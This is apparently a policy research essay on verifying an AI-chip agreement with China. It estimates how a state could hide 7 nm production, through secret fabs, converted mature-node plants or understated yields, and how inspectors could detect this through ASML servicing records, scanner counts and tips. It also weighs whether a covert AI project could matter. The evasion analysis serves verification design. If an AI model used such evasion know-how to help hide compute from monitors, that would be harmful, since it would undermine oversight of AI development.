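Immersion scanners are the best single item to track because a fab needs them and nearly all of them came from ASML. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, each scanner needs specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does that work on site. A hidden plant with five scanners would therefore need about ten services a year, and any ASML engineers who did the work would have to know the plant's location.

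No sensible state would invite ASML's engineers into a secret chip plant, so ASML would have a record of selling the hidden scanners but no recent record of servicing them. Inspectors could ask ASML for both lists and visit every machine that appeared only on the first. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that more than 300 of ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines are running in Chinese fabs. If that is right and ASML still serviced 90% of them, about 30 would need tracing, which would take a small team a few weeks.

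Outsiders can't do this check themselves. The AI Futures Project counts about 180 deep-ultraviolet machines imported from 2021 to 2024, while Fedasiuk and Torres estimate about 90 immersion machines for 2024 alone and a total fleet of several hundred. The counts cover different years and probably different types of machine, but they differ by far more than the five scanners a hidden plant would need. ASML has the exact list, but it may become outdated because, according to Patel and colleagues, a Chinese buyer can have a tool delivered to a warehouse and later move it into any fab.

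The check gets weaker as Chinese fabs learn to maintain their own machines. Tom's Hardware reports that they have been using third-party engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML scanners running. If half of the 300 were maintained that way, inspectors would have 150 machines to trace instead of 30, and a scanner supposedly broken up for parts might be running elsewhere. Inspectors should count a retired scanner as working until they have seen it destroyed, as Scher and colleagues propose for accelerators.

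The MATCH Act, which has been before the US Congress since April 2026, would make secret plants harder to detect. It would end the servicing of advanced machines already in China. ASML would then service no scanners in the country, so a missing service record would no longer help identify a secret plant. The ban might also hurt such a plant badly. In 2024 Patel and colleagues judged that if Washington cut off all equipment with any American content, Chinese fabs would be severely handicapped within six months, if they could run at all. But critics quoted by IO+ expect Chinese firms to respond by taking apart, modifying and copying the scanners, and Schilling, in *Lithografie im Chipkrieg*, also argues that a ban could help China.

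Someone who expects no agreement has a reasonable case for the ban. Under an agreement, it would be much better to keep ASML's engineers working in China, provided they service only scanners at registered addresses and report what they find there. A state could still maintain a few hidden machines by itself, but with more breakdowns and worse yields.

### Is the supply chain too narrow to copy in secret?

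People usually dismiss the possibility of hidden plants because they think nobody could secretly rebuild a supply chain that depends on ASML's EUV machines, TSMC's fabs and Nvidia's designs. This argument holds for almost every country, since a state with no advanced chip industry would have to import all its equipment and materials and train its entire workforce.

China doesn't have to rebuild that chain, however, because SMIC already makes Huawei's dies without EUV. A hidden line would need about five ASML machines, fewer than 2% of the roughly 300 thought to be running in China, and the narrowness of the world's supply chain wouldn't prevent someone from moving them to another building.

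The other tools are even less of an obstacle. Chinese firms received 35% of what the country's fabs spent on equipment in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry figures in Tom's Hardware. Their share passed 40% in etching and deposition and reached 25% in measurement tools. Fabs adding capacity must now buy at least half the equipment for it from Chinese suppliers. Foreign toolmakers' sales records would have covered nearly everything in a Chinese fab a few years ago, but they will soon cover less than half the equipment in some new ones.

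Lithography is the exception, at 18%, and most of that is for older processes and packaging. In November 2026 SMEE, the established Chinese scanner maker, said that its dry scanners had processed more than 10 million wafers on domestic logic and memory lines and were available over 92% of the time (*China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, Global Times, Chinese state media). No independent source has confirmed this. Dry scanners can't print the finest layers of a 7 nm chip, but they could print some of the coarse ones, freeing time on the immersion machines.

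Domestic immersion scanners matter more, because ASML would have no record of them. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported their production in July 2026. Aishengna planned to build about five that year and roughly 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Potkin's source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. They reportedly print 28 nm features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with several, but no one has published their speed or their overlay, which is how precisely one exposure lines up with the last. The multiple exposures of a 7 nm process work only if the overlay is precise enough.

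If Aishengna's machines ran at half the speed of ASML's, the hypothetical line would need about ten of them. The 2026 output would equip half a line and the 2027 target would equip two, under the generous assumptions that every machine worked and none went to a declared fab.

A month before the news, the AI Futures Project forecast that Chinese immersion scanners capable of 7 nm would reach large-scale commercial use between 2032 and 2038. Five test machines don't refute that, because the forecast was for a demanding milestone. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* reports a UBS analyst's guess of two to five years for mass production, but that guess is for something less than reliable 7 nm output. A hidden plant, though, wouldn't need a commercially successful scanner. SMIC has little use for a scanner that ruins half its wafers while it can still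 run ASML's, but a government could tolerate one.

A fab could also use domestic scanners indirectly, by putting them on its declared 28 nm lines and quietly moving the ASML machines they replaced to a secret plant. An agreement would therefore have to cover the scanner makers as well as the fabs. That should be easy for now, since one company is building 5 machines this year and perhaps 20 next year. Inspectors could number each machine before it left the factory. They could also monitor the supply of parts, since Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components still come from Japan and that delays in getting them have held output to about five machines.

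The narrow-chain argument is much stronger for processes below 7 nm. China's EUV prototype produces light but has not yet exposed a wafer. Beijing wants working chips from it by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic, and the AI Futures Project's estimates for large-scale commercial use run from 2037 to 2044. An imported EUV machine would be very hard to hide, because it weighs around 180 tons and ASML is the only maker. Yet *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China* (Chen, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the US government confronted ASML in June 2026 with its concern that one had reached China. Days later, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) described the rumour as an object of ridicule. The rumour was probably wrong, but the fact that the US government took it to ASML suggests that Washington doesn't keep its own complete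 list of where the machines are.

### A known plant with a secret purpose

A state could secretly process 7 nm wafers in a publicly known plant that outsiders believe makes something else, such as the 28 nm chips used in cars and televisions. The industry calls older generations like 28 nm "mature nodes".

China has come close to this even though it had no agreement to evade. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, had started developing a 7 nm process the year before at its Fab 6 in Shanghai, with help from Huawei and the toolmaker SiCarrier. Officially, Fab 6 runs 22 and 28 nm processes, according to Brandsit's *China is arming itself with AI chips. Hua Hong implements 7nm technology*. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, which carried the same story, noted that nobody had reported the work before. The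 Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing* reports that Huali planned a capacity of several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. That is about the size of the hypothetical line, and Huali's plan would have reached it in two years at most, at a publicly known fab.

Huali had commercial reasons to keep quiet and also risked sanctions, but it wasn't hiding from inspectors. Still, the case is useful because several people exposed the project by talking to a reporter, and satellite images could not have shown the difference.

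The fabs linked to Huawei follow a similar pattern. In 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated that this network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment that year, up from effectively nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They describe one member, Pengjin, which could import most advanced tools because it officially makes gallium nitride chips rather than advanced logic chips. It was building its clean room across the street from PXW, an advanced logic maker under US sanctions. Patel and colleagues concluded that Washington should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable, because nobody can control how a tool is used once it has arrived. That may be too sweeping for export controls, but it is the right starting assumption for inspectors.

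A cheating state is much more likely to make AI chips secretly at a known plant than to build a secret one. A known plant already has power, water, a gas supply and trained staff, so it would be ready sooner. It can also have immersion scanners for legitimate reasons, and its photoresist deliveries look normal. The main risk for the state is that inspectors can visit a known plant, so it would choose one the agreement didn't cover.

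That makes the agreement's definition of a covered plant very important, and the nominal size of a process in nanometres is a poor basis for it. Patel and colleagues say that the US rules of 2023 changed how the size of memory features is calculated, which took the memory maker CXMT's process out of the controls even though the process itself had not changed. CXMT also renamed the process, from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. Covering every plant that has an immersion scanner would be safer. Inspectors would have many more sites to visit, including those of honest car-chip makers, but they could keep most visits short.

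Inspectors can compare a plant's scanners with its declared products. A fab that declares 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm, each needing about ten immersion exposures, would need 400,000 exposures a month, which two scanners could manage at their theoretical rate. Secretly making another 5,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, with 100 exposures each, would add 500,000. The fab would then need more than twice as many immersion scanners as its declared output could justify, and an inspector could count them in an afternoon. The plant could explain some of the excess as spare capacity, but hardly all of it.

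An agreement that covered every such plant would push a state determined to cheat back towards a wholly secret one, which would need a new building, take a long time to start production and have an inexperienced crew.

### Natanz and Fordow

Iran's two uranium enrichment plants are the best-known examples of undeclared plants that outsiders found. Iran began building Natanz, which has large underground halls, around 2000. An Iranian exile group revealed it in August 2002, and the IAEA first visited in February 2003, before Iran had enriched any uranium there. Fordow, dug into a mountain near Qom, took longer to become public. Iran was working on it by 2007 at the latest and told the IAEA about it in September 2009, days before the American, French and British leaders made it public. Western intelligence agencies had already been following the site for some time. Enrichment there began more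 than two years after the disclosure.

The world learned of both plants two or three years into construction, before they produced anything, and inspectors did not discover either one. The 2023 study of nuclear verification describes this as the normal arrangement, in which national intelligence agencies pass tips to the IAEA, which then investigates. The arrangement doesn't always work in time. The IAEA did not conclude that a building in Syria had "very likely" been a secret reactor until several years after Israel bombed it.

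If hidden fabs were discovered as quickly as Natanz or Fordow, a newly built one would probably be exposed before it reached a useful yield. Converting an existing fab, as at Huali, could take less than two years, so it might not be discovered in time.

Iran argued that its original arrangements with the IAEA required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so the construction itself broke no rule. An agreement on chips should instead require a state to declare a fab, or any conversion to an advanced process, when it decides to go ahead. Otherwise, a state found with a half-built secret plant would not have violated the agreement.

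In other ways the comparison is too hopeful. Iran had no large civilian enrichment industry for Natanz to blend into, so anyone who identified the centrifuge halls knew at once that they mattered. China has a large and growing number of ordinary fabs. Iran also depended on foreign parts and foreign smugglers, whom intelligence agencies had penetrated, while more of what a Chinese fab needs comes from Chinese firms every year. And nobody knows how many secret plants have gone undiscovered, because the known cases are by definition the ones that someone found. (The study argues that few nuclear programmes have stayed hidden, partly because states want others to know about their weapons. A state hiding accelerators would have no such motive to announce them.)

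A secret fab would be easier to detect than the Fordow enrichment plant in one respect. Fordow's few thousand centrifuges could run on very little electricity, and a centrifuge plant needs few supplies besides uranium. A fab uses many megawatts and a steady flow of photoresist, gases and spare parts, so it leaves new traces every month it runs, which gives observers repeated chances to notice it.

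Inspectors also need to be able to investigate a suspect site once they find it. The Additional Protocol, a stronger set of safeguards that the IAEA introduced in the 1990s after Iraq nearly built a bomb despite inspections, makes it much easier for inspectors to visit places a state hasn't declared. Even so, for 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under these rules had any undeclared nuclear activity. Most of those 60 were surely hiding nothing. Chip inspectors would face the same slow work in a country with far more buildings to rule out, and they would need the right to enter a "mature-node" fab based on a tip, without first proving the tip true.

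## How much computing power could be hidden, and whether it would matter

Inspectors might miss something at every stage. SMIC could understate its yield, CXMT could hold back some memory, and a converted phone-chip plant could package undeclared accelerators. But each accelerator needs logic dies, usually memory, and time on a packaging line, so the state could build only as many as the scarcest of these allows, even if it had hidden more of the others.

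### The bottleneck

hidden accelerators ≤ packaging yield × min(D/d, S/s, P)

D is the number of good logic dies the state has hidden, and d is the number each accelerator needs. S and s are the corresponding numbers for HBM stacks. D and S include anything the state hid before the agreement. P is the number of packages that hidden lines can start, and "min" means the smallest of the three terms. For an Ascend 910C, d is 2 and s is 8.

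In the running example, the fab hides 60,000 good dies a month by declaring a 40% yield when the true yield is 55%. That is enough for 30,000 packages. The other two terms depend on when the agreement starts and how good the hidden packaging line is, so the example has more than one answer:

- Memory is scarce. CXMT puts 30,000 wafers a month into HBM, as SemiAnalysis expects for the end of 2026, and understates its yield by five points. That hides about 100,000 stacks a month.
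- Memory is plentiful. CXMT has reached 100,000 HBM wafers a month, the forecast for 2028, and understates its yield by six points. That hides about 400,000 stacks.
- Memory is plentiful, but a new crew runs a small packaging line and ruins half of what it starts.

| | Scarce memory | Plentiful memory | Weak packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of hidden dies a month | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
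| Sets of eight hidden stacks a month | 12,500 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Packages the hidden line can start a month | 60,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Packaging yield | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Stage that binds | Memory | Logic dies | Packaging |
| Working accelerators a year | 112,500 | 270,000 | 60,000 |
| H100e a year | 90,000 | 216,000 | 48,000 |

(The first two columns assume that Huawei adapts the 910C's package to CXMT's stacks. So does the third.)

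Hiding more output at one stage of production gains the state little if another stage is the bottleneck. If SMIC told the same lie about 20,000 wafers a month, it would hide four times as many dies, but in the plentiful-memory case memory stacks would run out at 50,000 packages a month. Hidden output would rise by only two-thirds, to 360,000 H100e a year. Likewise, in the scarce-memory case, inspectors could halve the number of hidden dies without reducing the number of accelerators built.

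In the weak-packaging case, though, the state stores 40,000 unused good dies every month. If the crew improves after a year, it will have 480,000 dies in stock, and the monthly limit won't apply until it has used them up.

Understating yield by 15 points would also be hard to get away with. If the fab understates it by 5 points, it hides 20,000 dies a month, logic dies are the limiting factor in both of the first two cases, and hidden production is 72,000 H100e a year.

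Accelerators without HBM are not limited by its supply. If the 5,000-wafer line made Ascend 950 dies and underreported its yield by 15 percentage points, it would divert about 107,000 of these smaller dies a month. If the dies were paired up in packages with phone-type memory and 90% of the packages worked, they would supply about 290,000 H100e a year. A state short of HBM would therefore get three times as much computing power from 950PRs as from 910Cs, with half the memory bandwidth per chip. The lower bandwidth would be a real drawback for training large models, but not a prohibitive one.

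The H100e figures for the 910C are based on its peak speed, which is about 0.8 times that of an H100. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* equates 16,000 910Cs with 5,000 to 5,500 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A typical Blackwell has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so this also gives a ratio of roughly 0.8. Performance in use is lower. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek concluded that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. At 60%, the plentiful-memory case gives 162,000 H100e a year instead of 216,000.

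### What others expect a state to hide

The 25,000 A100s that reportedly trained GPT-4 equal about 7,900 H100e, so even the weak-packaging case would supply six such clusters a year. Hidden production looks smaller next to more recent totals. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which was about 3% of the world's stock at that time and comparable to what xAI, a leading US developer, had. A hidden line making 216,000 H100e a year would take three years to match the smuggled total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates that put China's total at roughly 2.8 million H100e, though it presents the figure as reliable only to within a factor of ten. A year of the hidden line's output would add about 8% to China's total.

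Smuggled chips would also give a cheating state a head start. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 of the 660,000 H100e, leaving about 360,000 not traced in any indictment or news report. That is more than a year and a half of the running example's best output.

The AI Futures Project has made the only detailed public estimate of what a state could hide from an agreement like Plan A. It assumes that China starts a competent diversion effort one year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently. It then estimates an 80% probability that China would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100e before allowing for the chance of detection. In the scenario branch where China cheats, the project assumes China obtains about 500,000 H100e,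 compared with roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

On that total, the interval for diverted chips runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The running example's best year of secret production is at the low end, so a year of production is a poor substitute for diverting existing chips. But the estimate treats diversion as a one-time share of the stock when the deal begins, whereas a fab keeps producing. In the best case, the fab would double the scenario's 500,000 H100e in a little over two years.

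According to Plan A, auditors would prevent undeclared production. Astral Codex Ten calls control of new chips "easy" and treats finding the existing ones as slightly harder. That seems right for chips from TSMC, but for SMIC, controlling new chips would probably be the harder task at first, because SMIC could report a falsely low yield to deceive auditors who only count wafers and finished packages.

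The estimate is also rather lenient toward a cheat because it requires "unambiguous evidence", while inspectors who could enter a building on a tip would act on much less. The one-year head start may be too short, though. According to IFP, the plan for the HBM controls leaked nearly six months ahead, which gave Huawei time to stockpile. Negotiations over a treaty would be in the news for longer than that. Members of the AI Futures Project had differing intuitions about covert projects, and the team thinks more work could improve the analysis a lot.

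### What would count as a significant quantity

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it can't rule out that a state could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, including an allowance for losses during manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon, and plans its inspections around those estimates. It aims to detect diversion of separated plutonium within about a month and of low-enriched uranium within about a year.

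The natural equivalent for chips is the smallest hidden stock that could train a forbidden model before anyone could respond:

significant quantity = operations needed for training / operations one H100e performs in the time available

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that 27 million H100e running for 100 days would perform about 3×10²⁹ operations, or 1.1×10²² each. That is generous, because an H100 running at peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic would perform about 0.85×10²² in that time, and real training runs often achieve less than half of the peak. A third of Epoch AI's rate is a more cautious estimate for a hidden cluster.

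| Training run | H100e needed for 100 days, Epoch AI's rate | At a third of that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2×10²⁵ operations (roughly GPT-4) | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 90,000 | 270,000 |
| 10²⁸ operations | 900,000 | 2.7 million |

The significant quantity could be a few thousand H100e or a few million, depending on which model the parties want to prevent. In its best year, the state in the running example produces enough for a training run of about 10²⁷ operations. If the agreement is meant to prevent a run of 10²⁸ operations, the state would need several years of that output to carry one out, or would have to add older chips to it.

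Existing proposals suggest how much unmonitored computing power their designers would accept. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 H100e for ordinary owners, but inspectors could never account for a whole country's chips to within 16. The AI Futures Project would let companies worldwide run AI for consumers on up to 100,000 H100e without recording the queries. It apparently accepts about that much unmonitored computing power, at least for running fairly weak models at known sites. A hidden stock of the same size would worry it more, because nobody could check what the chips were doing.

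Some analysts would prefer a share of the world total, say 1%, to a fixed number, but a share would allow more hidden computing power as the total grows. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper on export controls, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. It argued that the decisive factor is not these totals but whether at least one Chinese developer can gather enough computing power to match the American ones. On that view, 200,000 H100e in one place would matter regardless of the national percentage.

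A fixed threshold would go out of date. The properties of plutonium don't change, but developers keep finding ways to train the same model with fewer operations. A state might not need to train a model at all. If it had stolen a leading model or kept one from before the agreement, its hidden chips could run copies from the first day. Inspectors would need a second, probably smaller threshold for that case.

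### Years of hidden output

If accelerators lasted for ever, a hidden line making 216,000 H100e a year would have 2.16 million after ten years. But they fail, and a secret project would have trouble replacing parts. If a constant share w of the stock fails each year and output is Q a year, the stock after t years is

stock = (Q/w) × (1 − e^(−wt))

| Years of production | No failures | 10% fail a year | 20% fail a year |
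|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 216,000 | 206,000 | 196,000 |
| 3 | 648,000 | 560,000 | 487,000 |
| 5 | 1.08 million | 850,000 | 683,000 |
| 10 | 2.16 million | 1.37 million | 934,000 |

If 20% of chips fail each year, an average life of five years, the stock can never exceed five years' output, or 1.08 million H100e. There is no good public data on how long Ascend chips last under heavy use, but the assumed failure rate hardly affects the stock in the first two or three years.

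Better algorithms shorten the time a hidden line needs to produce a significant quantity of computing power. If the parties set that quantity at 10 million H100e and algorithms stood still, the line would need 46 years, even without failures. If better algorithms halved the requirement every five years, it would need less than 11 years, and if they halved it every year, less than four. For a starting quantity of 1 million H100e, the three figures are about 4.6, 3.0 and 1.6 years. When algorithms improve that fast, setting the original threshold ten times higher adds only about two years. An agreement that relies on a hidden stock being too small to matter must therefore also slow the spread of better algorithms or keep lowering its threshold.

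The state would also have to keep the line secret. Epoch AI's model of smuggling assumes that investigators and journalists detect 25% of diverted chips, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. These figures are guesses, and they describe a share of chips rather than an annual chance of detection. But if a hidden line had a 25% chance of exposure each year, the total chance would pass 50% after about two and a half years, by which time the line would have made about 520,000 H100e. After five years the chance of exposure would be 76%, or 41% if the annual chance were 10%. These calculations assume that the annual chance stays the same, so they overstate the risk of exposure if a line that stays secret for a year is likely to be well hidden.

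Exposing hidden production would do more than stop further output. Epoch AI points out that catching one smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments. Similarly, the logs of a captured packaging line would reveal how many accelerators it had already produced, unless the state destroyed the logs first. That count would not show where the accelerators are.

Running the accelerators leaves a bigger trace than making them. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which links 384 of its 910Cs, reportedly draws about 560 kW, or nearly 1.5 kW per accelerator. The 270,000 accelerators in the plentiful-memory case would need close to 400 MW, at least 14 times what the hidden fab itself would use. The state could spread them over forty sites of 10 MW each, but it would struggle to train one large model across those sites, the use that is decisive in CSIS's argument.

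*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on monitoring data centres, borrows from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, who cheats only if likely to stay hidden. A state like this is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the harm from being caught exceeds the benefit of cheating. If exposure would hurt a government five times as much as the hidden accelerators would help it, a chance of detection above 20% is enough. This works well when the accelerators offer a modest advantage, but it fails if the government believes the hidden project would win it everything, because no penalty could then be five times as large as the gain.

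### Would a small hidden stock matter?

The AI Futures Project thinks hidden computing power mostly wouldn't matter under Plan A, because the declared total keeps growing. In its scenario, about half of the 200 million H100e are used for AI research, which is 200 times what the covert project has. The plan is also designed to get most of its progress from more hardware instead of better algorithms, because the covert project can use algorithms that the declared companies publish but can't use their chips.

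Some readers found it hard to believe that the covert project in the scenario would need more than ten years to build superintelligence, when the slowdown starts only about a year before the United States would otherwise have built it. The Plan A team replies that computing power is a key driver of progress. In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the team says that a covert project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading developers had before the deal. If progress were strictly proportional to computing power, one year of the leading developers' work would take the covert project 30 years, so the figure of more than ten years already assumes that the project progresses faster than its computing power alone would suggest.

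The same comment estimates around a 10% chance that a covert project reaches "TED-AI" undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then. ("TED-AI" means AI that beats top human experts at nearly all mental work.) If those numbers are anywhere near right, a hidden fab is one of the lesser threats to Plan A.

The main objection is that hardware may not stay so important. A common rough estimate is that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and one H100 can do that much arithmetic. If someone found an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, the project's median hidden stock could run more than a million human-level minds. Researchers who work on small models might find such an algorithm, and Plan A would require its publication. The team answers that such sudden leaps have rarely been made with far less computing power than the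 leading developers have, and that people have long tried and failed to copy the brain's design. This is fair evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about the 2030s, when the plan expects millions of AIs to be doing research.

Growth in declared computing power makes a secret stock of 500,000 H100e look trivial, but it also makes a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. Critics such as Tom Davidson call the extra data centres "dry tinder", since a government that left the deal could turn them to forbidden research almost at once. The project's own estimate is that a breakdown or serious decay of the deal is about five times as likely as a successful covert project.

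If an agreement freezes or dismantles computing power, the declared total no longer outgrows the hidden stock. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a covert project with 100,000 GPUs, which it says would give a state little advantage under Plan A. But if the powers had dismantled the chip supply chain around 2030 and were still arguing in 2040 about how to restart, ten years of secret work on algorithms might have made the project ten or a hundred times more efficient, and left it a few years from AI that can do AI research by itself.

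One critic of Plan A, who would rather dismantle the supply chain, doubts that hidden computing power would matter much. The critic argues that governments frightened enough to blow up their own lithography machines might not want to cheat, and that spies would have a better than 70% chance of finding a hidden project, which the other side would then bomb. The critic adds that a hidden AI would find little to seize in a world without giant data centres and robot factories, and that most of the chips would break after about five years. The AI Futures Project disputes the first point, arguing that even a frightened state gains from having slightly better AI than its rival. If both states think AI is dangerous, they will agree on a lower limit but still be tempted to exceed it.

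The critic's last reason depends on there being no hidden fab. Without new chips, a stock of 100,000 H100e that loses 20% a year falls to about 37,000 in five years and 14,000 in ten. In the weak-packaging case, a hidden fab would add 48,000 H100e a year, which would more than replace the losses from the start and push the stock towards 240,000. Undeclared production on that scale would add very little to a world total of 200 million H100e. In a world that had dismantled its fabs, it could be the largest source of new AI chips, but the plant would also stand out far more, since no other plant would have a reason to buy the same photoresist or run the same scanners.
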